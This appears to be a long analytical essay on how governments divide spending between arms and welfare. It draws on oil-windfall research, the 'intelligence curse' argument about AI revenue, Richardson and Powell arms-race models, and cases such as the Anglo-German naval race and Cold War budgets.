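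American experience suggests that the choice between military and social spending depends heavily on who governs. In *Guns, Butter, and Growth*, Carter, Ondercin and Palmer (2021) used quarterly data from 1947 to 2007 to predict military spending, social spending, growth, taxes, debt and the money supply from the past values of all six. They then estimated how an increase in military spending would affect social spending under leaders with different priorities. Social spending would fall if leaders cared most about low taxes or low debt, but rise along with military spending if they cared most about protecting welfare.

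Carter and colleagues represented these priorities indirectly, by changing the order in which the six quantities could affect one another within a quarter. They found that the trade-off is sensitive to such assumptions, which may be why earlier researchers disagreed about whether it existed. Their results do not show what any particular president would do.

Eloranta and Kauppila's study of Finland is often a useful counterexample to the idea of a fixed budget, but its main statistical result is weaker than it looks. The two historians measured the trade-off between military and social spending from 1920 to 1991 by dividing the total of the two in one period by the total in the period before. If military spending falls from 3 to 2 and social spending rises from 5 to 6, the total stays at 8 and the ratio is 1, a perfect trade-off. If military spending stays at 3 while social spending rises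 from 5 to 6, the ratio is 9/8.

This ratio accounted for about half of the variation in Finland's central budget, and Eloranta and Kauppila concluded that the lack of a trade-off between military and social spending had driven the budget up. But both are parts of that budget, so when they grow together, the budget will usually grow too, whatever the cause. Eloranta and Kauppila call their results tentative and warn about this kind of overlap.

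Their history of Finland is more persuasive than the ratio. A peace treaty with the Soviet Union kept Finnish military spending low after 1945, which left room in the budget for welfare, but governments made little use of that room for fifteen years. The welfare state began to grow quickly only in the 1960s.

Most of these studies test only whether social spending falls when military spending rises. But in a growing economy, a government can pay for arms by letting welfare spending grow more slowly than it otherwise would have, which would not show up as a cut in any budget. Little evidence of cuts is therefore compatible with a moderate trade-off between military and social spending.

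### The peace dividend after 1990

The end of the cold war gave governments a chance to cut military spending. The United States cut its own from more than 5% of GDP in 1990 to about 3% by the end of the decade, which freed roughly 2% of GDP a year. Its European allies also made cuts. Russia cut the most, but its economy was collapsing at the same time, so much of the money it had spent on arms was not available for other uses.

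Across 167 countries, Bolouri and colleagues found that civilian spending rises by about 5% of GDP when military spending falls by 10% of GDP, but falls by less than 2% of GDP when military spending rises by the same amount. At these rates, a country that raised its military spending by 2% of GDP and later reversed the increase would first cut civilian programmes by up to 0.4% of GDP and then expand them by 1%. Its military spending would be back where it started, and its civilian budget would be larger. *Funding and Defunding Military Spending* (Bolouri, Lohse and Qari, 2025), an earlier version of the research, describes the state as permanently larger afterwards.

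The other half of the saving goes to lower borrowing or lower taxes. Much of the American peace dividend was used this way, and the federal government ran budget surpluses from 1998 to 2001. Voters who want less military spending do not always want more welfare spending, and Eloranta and Kauppila point out that military cuts may simply shrink the total budget.

*The Fiscal Legacy of War* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2025) compares how military spending and social transfers changed during booms and recessions in the United States since the Second World War. During booms, sustained increases in social transfers followed cuts in military spending, and higher tax revenue from growth paid for part of the increases. During recessions, military spending and transfers both rose, usually financed by borrowing. The savings from disarmament are therefore hard to separate from the revenue from growth.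 In the 1990s the United States had both, and its budget would have improved somewhat even without the defence cuts.

The peace dividend also depended on the end of the Cold War rivalry. American output had been growing for decades before 1990, but growth alone had not reduced the military budget in real terms for long. A productivity gain from AI would make a similar dividend affordable, but the 1990s are a poor guide to how governments would use that gain while they still had a powerful rival.

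### The industrial and post-war episodes on the three measures

For the United States, amounts are relative to an output of 100 in the first year of each period.

| Episode | Amount spent | Burden | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich countries, 1960–95 | Rose | 3.4% to 2.0% | Less than 2% |
| United States, 1960–2024 | 9 to 22 | 9% to 3.4% | About 2.4% |
| World, recent decades | Tripled, roughly level per head | Fell | About a third of the original burden |
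| United States, 1990s | Fell | More than 5% to about 3% | Negative, as output grew |

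## What governments do with windfalls that do not depend on workers

Taxes on people's work and spending funded the growth of welfare states in Europe and North America. A government that exports oil depends on far fewer people, because a small workforce can bring in most of its revenue. Income that a government receives without taxing its citizens' work is a windfall, and oil is the most studied kind. Some writers on AI expect machines that can do most jobs to put ordinary governments in a similar position, which makes the spending of oil states the closest precedent.

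### How a windfall frees a ruler

Early modern rulers often had to make concessions to collect taxes, but a ruler with oil revenue can avoid this. He can keep taxes low, give jobs and subsidies to the people whose support he needs, and pay police to control the rest. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state, after the rentier, who lives on income from property instead of work.

*Oil and Revolutionary Governments* (Colgan, 2010) extends this reasoning to war. Most leaders avoid risky wars partly because they could lose power if defeated, but oil money lets a leader buy the loyalty of people who might remove him. Saddam Hussein fought Iran for eight years and gained almost nothing, then invaded Kuwait and lost, and still ruled Iraq until a foreign army overthrew him. Colgan found no leader of an oil-exporting state who had lost power because of a reckless foreign policy.

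Hoffman's tournament model can also show what happens when revenue becomes easier to raise for only one of two rivals. Each ruler's best choice is

effort = prize × rival's cost ÷ (sum of both costs)²

When two rulers compete for the earlier prize of 100 and effort costs each of them 1 per unit, each puts in 25 units. If oil halves one ruler's cost, he raises his effort to 44, while his rival, whose chances are now worse, cuts back to 22. Total effort rises from 50 to 67.

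Oil also gives a government reasons to avoid war. Fighting can interrupt exports, and foreign governments can freeze the assets that oil states hold abroad, as the United States did with Iran's during the hostage crisis. We cannot determine from theory alone which effect is stronger.

### Oil and military budgets

Oil producers spend heavily on their militaries. In 2014, 20 countries spent more than 4% of GDP on their militaries, according to a post on OUPblog by a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Thirteen of them were major oil producers, including the seven that spent the largest shares, among them Oman, Saudi Arabia and Algeria. Only three of the 20 were functioning democracies and 14 had a current or recent armed conflict, so the list does not separate the effect of oil from the effects of war and dictatorship.

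In *Oil and Conflict* (2013), Cotet and Tsui came closer to separating them. They followed more than 100 countries from 1930 to 2003. Countries with more oil had more civil wars, but this link disappeared once they compared each country with itself over time. They then used the luck involved in exploration. If two governments drill equally hard, only one may strike oil, so a discovery is partly due to chance rather than politics. Discoveries raised military spending in nondemocratic countries, but there was little robust evidence that they led to more political violence.

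This is the best evidence that a windfall by itself can enlarge a military budget, but the money may have had little to do with foreign rivals. Cotet and Tsui suggest that oil-rich autocrats spend the money to deter challengers at home. Military budgets do not separate this spending from spending on forces meant to threaten other countries.

Pierre-Louis Vézina's work on arms imports, summarised in King's College London's *Discovery of oil and gas can perpetuate resource curse in developing countries*, found the opposite pattern across regime types. Arms imports rose after big oil and gas discoveries, and they rose most in the most democratic countries. The two findings can both be true, because imports are only one part of military spending, and an autocrat may spend more on guards without importing any arms. Vézina also suggests that sellers may have pushed some of the purchases, for instance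 by using arms deals to offset the cost of the oil they bought. Total spending is the better measure of how a government divides its revenue.

The most famous case is the Persian Gulf after 1973, when the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Iran and Saudi Arabia became two of the largest customers for American weapons. The Shah of Iran, an American ally, bought advanced fighters, ships and missiles, which passed to a government hostile to the United States after the 1979 revolution. *Military Expenditures and Natural Resources* (Ali and Abdellatif, 2015) found that oil income was also associated with higher military spending across the Middle East and North Africa between 1987 and 2012.

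Even so, Libya under Muammar Qaddafi, one of the most aggressive oil states, spent a minority of its revenue on the military. It fought repeatedly in Chad and financed armed groups around the world. Its military spending reached 25% of government revenue in some years, according to the Wilson Center, compared with roughly 80% in early modern Europe.

The military burden, or military spending as a share of GDP, is an unreliable measure for oil states because the price of oil changes GDP. Suppose a country produces 100, half of it oil, and spends 8 on its forces. The oil price doubles, output rises to 150 and the government raises military spending to 12. The burden is still 8%, although military spending has risen by half. If the oil price then falls back and the government keeps spending 12, the burden jumps to 12% with no increase in spending.

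### Which oil states start conflicts

Colgan defines a petrostate as a state whose net oil exports bring in at least 10% of GDP. According to Colgan's book *Petro-Aggression*, petrostates entered an average of 0.69 militarized disputes a year between 1945 and 2001, compared with 0.44 for other states. A militarized dispute is any incident in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another, so most are much smaller than wars.

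To explain the difference, Colgan classified 1,076 governments in 170 countries by whether they were revolutionary. A government counted as revolutionary if its leader came to power through force or mass protest and it made dramatic changes in at least three of seven areas, such as property, religion and the status of women. Colgan then estimated how many disputes a typical state would start each year, holding population, income and other characteristics at their averages.

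| Disputes started per year | Other governments | Revolutionary governments |
|---|---|---|
| States without large oil exports | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Petrostates | 0.09 | 0.39 |

Oil more than doubled the rate under revolutionary governments but made almost no difference under ordinary ones. Oil did not seem to cause the revolutions, since revolutionary governments ruled about 16% of the time in both groups of states.

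The high figure comes from only 125 years of revolutionary rule in petrostates, many of them in Iraq, Iran and Libya. It held when Colgan removed each important country in turn, so no single dictator accounts for it. The timing of conflicts also supports the idea that money matters. Until about 1970, when oil was cheap, petrostates were no more prone to conflict than other states. Hendrix (2017) reanalysed Colgan's data in *Oil prices and interstate conflict* and found that petrostates entered more disputes when prices were high.

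### Oil as a target

A windfall can also attract attack. Caselli, Morelli and Rohner (2013), in *The Geography of Inter-State Resource Wars*, reasoned that an army can seize an oilfield near the border more easily than one deep inside a country. An oilfield's distance from the border should therefore affect the risk of conflict if greed for oil is the cause, but not if oil causes conflict only by paying for weapons, because a distant field brings in as much money as a near one.

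They measured how far the nearest oilfield lay from the border, or from the other country's coast, in 606 pairs of neighbouring countries after 1945. Two neighbours without oil had a 3.1% chance per year of a conflict involving the use of force. When only one had oil, the estimated risk in percentage points was

risk = 3.1 + 8.5 − 9.1 × (1 − e^(−d))

where d is the distance in hundreds of kilometres. Oil right at the border gives a risk of 11.6%. At 100 km the risk is 5.8%, at 200 km it is 3.7%, and beyond that the oil makes little difference. When both countries had oil, the risk was 4.1% if their fields were equally far from the border, at a middling distance, and 8.6% if one field was at the border and the other far away.

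The estimates control for lasting differences between countries, so they do not just reflect a few conflict-prone countries. Most of the estimates lose statistical significance when each pair of countries is compared only with itself over time, because few pairs found new oil near the border or moved the border. A country's total oil, as opposed to where the oil was, showed little independent effect on conflict.

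Caselli and colleagues also found that the country with oil was less likely than its neighbour to be the attacker, which appears to contradict Colgan. They compared only neighbours and used more controls, and they doubt that anyone can reliably say who started a dispute. But much of the difference is consistent with Colgan's table, in which ordinary petrostates started slightly fewer disputes than other states and account for about five-sixths of the petrostate years.

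In terms of Adams's model, oil near a border raises the contestable share (θ), the part of two rivals' surplus that can be won or lost by force. This gives both sides a reason to arm, whatever the owner does with the revenue.

### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Oil money has also paid for generous welfare and for savings. When Norway found oil in 1969, it already had competitive elections, a working tax office and a growing welfare state. The government takes most of the profits through taxes and its own stakes in the fields, and pays them into a fund that invests abroad. Under a 2001 rule, it aims to spend only the fund's expected return, now estimated at about 3% a year. A windfall of 100 therefore adds about 3 to each year's budget for arms, welfare and everything else, and the government still needs ordinary taxes. Van der Ploeg (2011), in *Natural Resources*, names Norway and Botswana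 as the standard examples of countries that did well from their resources.

The Gulf monarchies had no such elections, but they gave citizens free health care, subsidised fuel and public jobs. Hagerdal (2021) contrasts Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates with more aggressive oil states. These three kept more limited forces, started few disputes and stayed close allies of the United States. Saudi Arabia went to war in Yemen in 2015, but it was otherwise cautious despite having one of the world's highest military burdens. Governments can spend heavily on arms to pay for protection as well as to prepare for an attack.

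The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog argue that autocrats share oil income when they see a threat to their survival. They compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea, which both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Oman's sultan came to power in 1970 during a left-wing rebellion in the south of the country, and he needed to win people over. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, a small circle around the president kept most of the money, and infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010.

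### Whether oil keeps autocrats in power

The resource curse is the idea that resource wealth harms a country's politics or economy. Haber and Menaldo tested the political version in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), using data from 1800 to 2006. Earlier researchers had mostly compared oil countries with other countries, which may differ in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make countries more autocratic. They judged that 45 of the 53 countries that relied on resources were unaffected or became more democratic, and that at most eight might have suffered a curse.

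Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right only about the years before roughly 1980. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without much oil did so at more than twice the rate of those producing at least $100 of oil per person a year, and at five times the rate of those producing at least $500. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic, as Haber and Menaldo observed, but other countries changed much more.

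Andersen and Ross attribute the break to a change in ownership. Until the 1970s, seven Western companies controlled most of the oil trade and kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the fields or forced better terms, and the money began to reach rulers directly. This cause is less certain than the timing of the break, because oil prices jumped in the same decade and a worldwide wave of democratisation followed. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) dates the curse to the 1990s instead. It contrasts Azerbaijan, where a former Soviet leader used oil revenue to consolidate his rule, with Georgia, where mass protests forced a former Soviet leader without oil revenue to resign in 2003.

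Haber and Menaldo's long series includes very little windfall income. As late as 1949, only four countries produced more than $100 of oil per person. Their finding therefore does not refute the claim that rulers who receive large windfalls become harder to remove. Ross (2013), in *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, considers that claim well supported.

*Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability* (Caselli and Tesei, 2011) found that windfalls left the political systems of existing democracies unchanged but made some autocracies more autocratic. Norway, Canada and Britain became large oil producers and remained democracies with extensive public health care and pensions.

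The cases differ mainly in who received the windfall and what could restrain the recipient. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept the money, so rulers gained little freedom. Where the state received it, elected governments had to answer to voters. Autocrats shared the money if they feared rebellion, and spent it on foreign adventures mainly if they already wanted to change the world around them.

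### The argument that AI would be a similar windfall

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version of this problem the "intelligence curse". They argue that since the Industrial Revolution, states have gained by looking after their people. Educated and healthy workers produce more and pay more tax, so schools, hospitals and reliable courts partly pay for themselves. If AI does nearly all work more cheaply than people can, companies stop hiring and governments draw their revenue from the companies that own or use AI. Spending on citizens then brings the government no return. Citizens also lose leverage because they have no labour to withdraw and little income to tax.

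In their account, rivalry makes this worse because a state that taxes its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income may fall behind one that lets its companies reinvest the money. Oil states expect their oil to run out or lose its value, which gives them a reason to train their people for other work. AI would keep improving, so its owners would never have that reason.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, consumers, officials and soldiers. As AI replaces people in each role, these institutions could gradually serve those interests less well, even without a sudden seizure of power. A government funded by AI profits would depend less on taxpayers, and one with automated police and weapons would not need soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

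The military part of the argument matters most for welfare. Governments that relied on mass armies had a reason to keep the poor healthy and loyal, and Oman's sultan had another because he feared revolt. A state that needed neither workers nor soldiers, and could put down any rebellion with machines, would lose both reasons as well as the economic one. Its leaders might still provide welfare because they cared about people or faced elections.

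### How far the comparison with oil holds

AI income would closely resemble oil income after the 1970s if a few companies earned most of it and a government taxed them. If the companies kept it, their owners would gain the independence that the theory assigns to rulers, as the oil companies did earlier. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so those governments were still far from relying mainly on company profits.

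Competition between AI companies could instead pass much of the gain to customers through lower prices. Households would then be better off, but the treasury would receive nothing unless the government taxed what they did with the money they saved. AI is also a less secure source of income than oil, because an AI company may lose its customers within months if a rival has a better model, while an oil company can hold a field for decades. This pressure also pushes companies and states to reinvest their profits in the next model before they pay for anything else.

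AI income may also be concentrated in a few countries. The others would receive no windfall and could lose part of their existing tax base, so they might come to depend on transfers from abroad. *The political transfer problem* (Ahmed, Schwab and Werker) found that the effects of such transfers depended on a country's existing institutions. In Latin America and Eastern Europe, a fall in foreign windfalls was associated with democratisation, but in Muslim countries a fall in aid was associated with more civil war.

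The record of established democracies is the strongest evidence against a general curse, but it does not test the whole argument. Norwegians can vote, but most of them also work, pay taxes and could go on strike, and their country still conscripts soldiers. Oil has never made an entire population unnecessary, even in the Gulf, where rulers import much of their labour but still rely on citizens to fill the army and the police. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can manage a windfall while its people still matter economically. If AI made them matter less, they would have to rely much more on elections to protect their welfare.

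The argument by itself also does not imply that military spending will rise. A ruler who no longer needs citizens could spend the savings on palaces, data centres or foreign investments. Oil states devoted more of their windfalls to arms when they feared a challenge at home, faced a threatening neighbour or had leaders who wanted to expand. A rich democracy with no serious rival would have little reason to spend an AI windfall on arms, but the United States and China each have a serious rival.

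### The oil booms on the three measures

Few studies report all three measures for oil states, and oil prices distort the military burden. The second row applies only to countries whose output grew.

| Episode | Amount spent | Burden | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran and Saudi Arabia after 1973 | Rose steeply | Swung with the oil price | Positive, but sensitive to the years chosen |
| Countries whose burden passed 4% between 2005 and 2014 | Rose faster than output | Below 4% to above 4% | More than the original burden |
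| Non-democracies after oil discoveries, 1930–2003 | Rose | Depends on how much output rose | Positive where output grew |
| Norway since the cold war | Grew more slowly than output | Fell | Less than the original burden |

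## How rivalry turns growth into an arms race

Oil states spent more of their windfalls on arms when a neighbour threatened them, and the neighbour could then arm in response. In an arms race, each rival raises its military spending in response to the other's. A state that grows richer and buys more weapons may therefore have to buy still more once its rival reacts. How far the build-up goes depends on how strongly each side reacts and on what stops it.

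### The security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants to attack. No government above them can enforce a promise of peace, so each arms to protect itself, and the weapons that protect one usually threaten the other. Political scientists call this the security dilemma.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, describes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built a railway, it could defend itself better against Russia, but if only Russia built one, Russia could attack more easily. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have wasted its money, but it would still be much safer than if Russia had built alone. The memorandum therefore favoured building. It never mentioned that both countries could save their money by building nothing.

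Jervis argues that the security dilemma is less severe when defending is easier than attacking, and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. But governments often disagree about which weapons are defensive. In 1932, the Germans claimed that even France's border forts were offensive. By contrast, *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (Rosato 2026) argues that great powers always face the dilemma and almost always respond by competing.

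The balance between attack and defence also affects how much states must spend. According to *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024), states are worst off when attackers have a moderate advantage. Deterrence then requires heavy spending, and the wars that still break out are larger and longer. If defence is much stronger, a small force is enough to deter an attack.

### Richardson's equations

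Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and pacifist, wrote the best-known model of an arms race after the First World War. He thought that people followed "their traditions, which are fixed, and their instincts, which are mechanical", as Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, quote him. His equations describe how fast each country's military spending changes:

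dx/dt = ky − ax + g  
dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here x and y are the two countries' spending. The terms k and l measure how strongly each reacts to the other's spending, while a and b measure how much its own spending strains it. The terms g and h stand for grievances, which make a country arm even against an unarmed rival. If grievances are positive, spending settles at a steady level when ab > kl, meaning that strain outweighs fear. The first country's steady level is

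x = (bg + kh) ÷ (ab − kl)

For two identical countries this simplifies to g ÷ (a − k). Suppose k is 0.5 and g is 1 for both.

| Strain (a) | Where each country's spending settles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 10 |
| 0.5 | Nowhere: it rises by 1 a year |
| 0.4 | Nowhere: it rises faster every year |

Suppose a, the strain per unit of spending, is 1. When neither country spends anything, each raises its spending at a rate of 1 a year. The rate falls to 0.5 once both spend 1, and to zero once both spend 2, because strain then balances fear and grievance. If a is 0.6 instead, spending is still rising at 0.8 a year when it reaches 2, and it levels off at 10. A 40% fall in strain per unit of spending therefore makes the final level five times as high.

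A drop in one country's strain can also raise its rival's spending. If a falls to 0.6 in the first country while b stays at 1 in the second, the first country's spending settles at about 4.3 and the second's at about 3.1. The second country spends over 50% more than before, although its own circumstances are the same.

Nothing in the equations connects the strain term a to income, so it is an assumption that a measures poverty and that growth therefore lowers it and makes arms races worse. Suppose strain did fall in proportion to output, so that doubling output from 100 to 200 halved a from 1.2 to 0.6. Each country's military spending would rise from 1.4 to 10, and its burden, the share of output spent on the military, would rise from 1.4% to 5%. If k and g stayed the same, the burden would always rise with output. But the burden fell in rich countries after 1960, so either strain fell by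 less than this, perhaps because governments spent the new revenue on pensions and health care, or governments had become less afraid of their rivals.

Slow reactions may be another source of instability. Faria and Martynyuk let each country respond to spending levels from some time ago, since intelligence, parliamentary debates and factory construction all take time. For identical countries, their condition for spending to settle becomes

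delay < π ÷ (2 × (a + k))

With a at 1 and k at 0.5, spending settles only if the delay is shorter than a limit of just over a year. With a longer delay, it swings ever more widely. This holds only if countries notice the strain of their own spending as late as they notice their rival's weapons. If finance ministries feel the cost at once and countries react late only to their rival, spending settles whenever a is greater than k, however long that delay is.

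*Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) makes a more basic objection. The countries in Richardson's model react to each other automatically instead of making decisions, and they cannot attack, so the equations cannot explain what the weapons are for.

### When arms deter an attack

According to its abstract, *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (Powell, 1993) models two states that must continually decide how to divide their resources between arms and the things they value for their own sake, and whether to attack. In the model, under certain conditions, neither state attacks and each spends a limited amount on arms.

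A simplified example shows why spending can level off. Two states each have an income of 100 a year, spend 10 on arms and consume 90. After a war, the winner would have 160 a year and the loser nothing. If each has an even chance of winning, a state that attacks can expect 80 a year on average, which is less than the 90 it consumes in peace. If one state let its forces run down until its rival's chance of winning reached 60%, the rival could expect 96 from attacking, which is more than it consumes in peace. Each state therefore needs enough arms to keep its rival's chance of winning below about 56%, and arms beyond that would add nothing to its safety.

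Now suppose that both incomes double, along with everything a war could win or destroy. If who wins depends only on the ratio between the two forces, spending the same shares of income on the military still keeps the peace. Military spending doubles, but its share of income stays the same, much as in Adams's model of the contestable share.

This peace depends on the order in which states act. Jackson and Morelli (2007), in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, explain that Powell's states take turns, so each chooses its arms knowing that the other can respond before its own next turn. In their own model, both states choose at the same time. If both were certain to match each other and stay at peace, either could save money by arming slightly less without provoking an attack. Unless the cost of war is very high or very low, each state's choice then becomes unpredictable, and eventually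 a heavily armed state meets a weakly armed one and attacks.

In Powell's model, arms also last for only one period, which fits spending on soldiers' wages better than spending on battleships. In Fearon's model, weapons accumulate and never wear out. In each period both states decide whether to build one more unit, and an attack succeeds only if the attacker's weapons outnumber the defender's by a certain ratio. The states stop building once neither could win by secretly adding one more unit.

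| Advantage an attacker needs | Units each state builds before stopping |
|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 to 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 to 1 | 3 |
| 1.1 to 1 | 11 |

Income does not appear in this table, so richer states stop at the same number of weapons as poorer ones, as long as weapons are cheap compared with what a conqueror would gain. Growth would prolong the race only if it let a state build more before its rival noticed. Real weapons wear out, so spending would fall to the cost of replacing them rather than to zero.

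All these models assume that arms deter attacks reasonably well. The economists Benmelech and Monteiro found that even sharp increases in military spending deter only slightly more conflict. If so, a state that arms for safety may get little safety for its money.

### Britain and Germany, 1898–1914

Germany began building a battle fleet under its navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned it, wanted two large warships for every three British ones. He expected that Britain would then have to treat Germany as an equal, according to Bönker's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015). Britain had long aimed for a fleet stronger than the next two combined. It later aimed instead for a navy about 60% larger than Germany's, as Brown recounts in *The Surface Fleets of World War I* (1989).

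These two aims were incompatible. If Germany had 20 ships, Britain would want 32. Germany would then want 21, and Britain 34. In Richardson's terms, k is 2/3 and l is 1.6, so kl is about 1.07. If each country moved towards its target, a and b would both be 1, so ab would be 1, which is less than kl. Spending would never settle unless one side ran short of money or changed its aim.

In 1911 the British navy minister gave Parliament figures for spending on new warships and their armaments, excluding the cost of running the fleets (Hansard, 1911).

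| Year | Britain (£ million) | Germany (£ million) | British spending per German pound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898–99 | 8.1 | 2.6 | £3.10 |
| 1904–05 | 13.0 | 4.3 | £3.00 |
| 1908–09 | 8.5 | 7.8 | £1.10 |
| 1911–12 (estimate) | 17.6 | 11.7 | £1.50 |

Over the whole period, British spending rose by slightly more than a pound for every extra German pound. That fits the pattern of an arms race, except between 1904 and 1908, when Britain cut its spending by a third while Germany's rose by four-fifths. Bönker explains that Britain had been building mainly against France and Russia. It settled its disputes with both, and Japan destroyed most of the Russian fleet in 1905. Britain responded strongly to Germany only after the German navy law of 1908, adding about £2.30 for every extra German pound over the next three years.

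Growth alone does not explain who won the naval race between Britain and Germany. Brown reports that German industrial output rose by 85% between 1898 and 1914, compared with 40% in Britain, and that Germany made more than twice as much steel. Yet Britain entered the First World War with 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers built or under construction, while Germany had 26. Germany also had to pay for a large army, and its parliament resisted new taxes. Its national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908. From 1912 it gave priority to the army because Russia was expanding its own.

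Britain was better able to tax. In 1909 the Liberal government had to pay for battleships and new pensions for the elderly. Its chancellor, David Lloyd George, had opposed the Admiralty's plans because he feared for the welfare programme, but then proposed paying for both with higher taxes on large incomes, inheritances and land. The House of Lords rejected this "People's Budget", forcing an election, and passed it only in April 1910. In this case, the arms race helped create a tax system that could also support a welfare state.

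Reforming governments often armed. In *Both Guns and Butter, or Neither*, Narizny (2003) compared how left-wing and conservative governments in Britain, France and the United States responded to foreign threats in periods between 1895 and 1986. In all but one case, left-wing governments did more to strengthen the military. Rearmament usually requires progressive taxes and more state control of the economy, so conservatives had more reason to rely on alliances or appeasement.

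A country can be in a serious arms race while its military burden is modest. The Anglo-German naval race took a small part of either economy. British output was a little over £2 billion a year, so new warships cost less than 1% of it even in 1911–12. According to *Militarism and the British Left, 1902–1914*, Britain's total military burden was lower than those of Germany, France and Russia for most of the decade before the war.

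### The United States and the Soviet Union

The cold war was far more expensive. American defence spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1950 to 14% in 1953, according to official budget figures. It fell to 9% by 1960 and 4.5% by 1979, then reached 6% in 1986. American intelligence agencies put Soviet defence spending at about 15% of output in the 1980s, though outside estimates ranged widely because the Soviet government hid much of its spending and set its own prices.

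The Soviet economy was about half the size of the American one. If the United States spends 6% of its output on arms, a rival with half the output must spend 12% to match it. In Richardson's terms, a given amount of spending strained the Soviet Union more. It kept spending anyway, because its leaders answered to no electorate and gave the military first claim on the best factories and engineers.

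American and Soviet budgets did not follow each other closely. The United States had three build-ups after 1948 (in 1950–53, 1965–68 and 1978–87), and each ended in a decline, according to an Independent Institute analysis. The first two paid for wars in Korea and Vietnam. Soviet spending kept growing through most of the 1970s while the American military shrank, and that growth had already slowed when the last American build-up began. A model in which each government responds to the other's latest budget fits this history poorly. American spending seems to have depended more on wars, crises and beliefs about Soviet intentions.

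The build-ups still took a much larger share of American growth than the military took over the long run. Between 1979 and 1986, output grew by about 21%, while military spending rose from 4.5% to about 7.3% of 1979 output, so the military took about 13% of the gain. Between 1950 and 1953 it took more than half. From 1960 to 2024 it took only 2.4%. A rich democracy can therefore spend a large part of its growth on arms for a few years while spending very little of it on them over several decades.

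### China since 1990

China shows how much a growing economy can spend without raising its burden. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) estimates that Chinese military spending was about 2.4% of GDP in 1990 and has stayed near 1.7% for most of the time since the mid-1990s. Output grew roughly 17-fold between 1990 and 2024. If output in 1990 is 100,

military spending in 1990 = 2.4% × 100 = 2.4  
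military spending in 2024 = 1.7% × 1,700 = 29  
share of the gain = (29 − 2.4) ÷ (1,700 − 100) = 1.7%

China's military spending rose to about 12 times its earlier level, although more than 98% of the country's economic growth went to other things. The Chinese government could therefore truthfully say that it had not put arms ahead of development, while its neighbours faced a far stronger military.

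These figures are uncertain. China's official budget leaves out some military costs, including part of its weapons research, so SIPRI's estimate is well above it, and the Pentagon's is higher still. A larger total would raise the military burden in every year, but would change the growth rate only if the uncounted spending had grown faster or slower than the rest.

China's neighbours reacted slowly. Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, cut its military burden from about 5% of GDP in 1990 to about 2% in the 2010s, before raising it again. Japan spent around 1% of GDP for decades and did not adopt a plan to reach 2% until 2022. Both may have relied on American protection, and both improved their relations with China for part of this period. In Richardson's terms, their k, the strength of their response to a rival's arms, was close to zero for twenty years and then rose. A formula with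 a constant k would have predicted a much earlier race.

### How far states answer a rival's spending

The naval estimates can depend heavily on the years chosen. For each extra pound Germany spent, Britain spent £1.26 less between 1904 and 1908, £2.30 more between 1908 and 1911, and £1.04 more over the whole period. Comparing two countries' budgets also cannot show whether they were responding to each other or both responding to a third country.

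Eloranta (2007), in *From the great illusion to the Great War*, studied the military spending of 16 countries together between 1870 and 1913. States spent more when their perceived enemies did, when total spending across the 16 countries rose, and when Britain and the United States held back. Eloranta concludes that Germany was not solely responsible for the arms race before 1914, because the restraint of the two richest powers encouraged others to arm.

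That last result complicates the security dilemma. If a leading power makes others feel safer by spending less, they should spend less too. But if it had been protecting them or keeping order, they may need to spend more to replace what it no longer provides. Whether restraint calms a rivalry depends on which effect is larger.

Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler compared countries around the world between 1960 and 1999 and found that governments spend a larger share of GDP on arms when their neighbours do. This supports the idea of regional arms races, though neighbours may also arm at the same time because they face the same insurgents or distant power.

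Good evidence shows that states respond to threats, but there is no reliable figure for k, the amount a state adds to its own military spending for each extra dollar a rival spends. Within a single rivalry, the response has ranged from clearly negative to more than two dollars for each dollar. I therefore put little trust in any forecast of an arms race that depends on a precise value of k.

### Why growth may reduce the wish for arms

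Growth gives states more money for arms, but it may also reduce what they can gain by using those arms. Erik Gartzke argues in *The Capitalist Peace* (2007) that economic development, open financial markets and shared interests explain much of the peace among rich countries. An army can seize farmland or a mine and keep most of its value, but it can't as easily seize engineers' skills or the trust between a bank and its customers. Occupying a country of educated people is also expensive.

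Financial markets may also help governments settle disputes without fighting. Investors tend to leave a country whose leader threatens war, so leaders who make threats anyway show that the issue matters more to them than the lost investment. The other side can then take the threat seriously and make a deal. Gartzke also expects rich states to keep fighting over other countries' policies, since wealth lets them send forces farther away.

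Many researchers have found that countries that trade more fight less, but Katherine Barbieri found no significant relationship. Germany was one of Britain's largest trading partners when the two went to war in 1914. Economists now study arming and trade together, as in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025). Even when trade makes war less attractive, a government may still want arms to bargain over a disputed territory.

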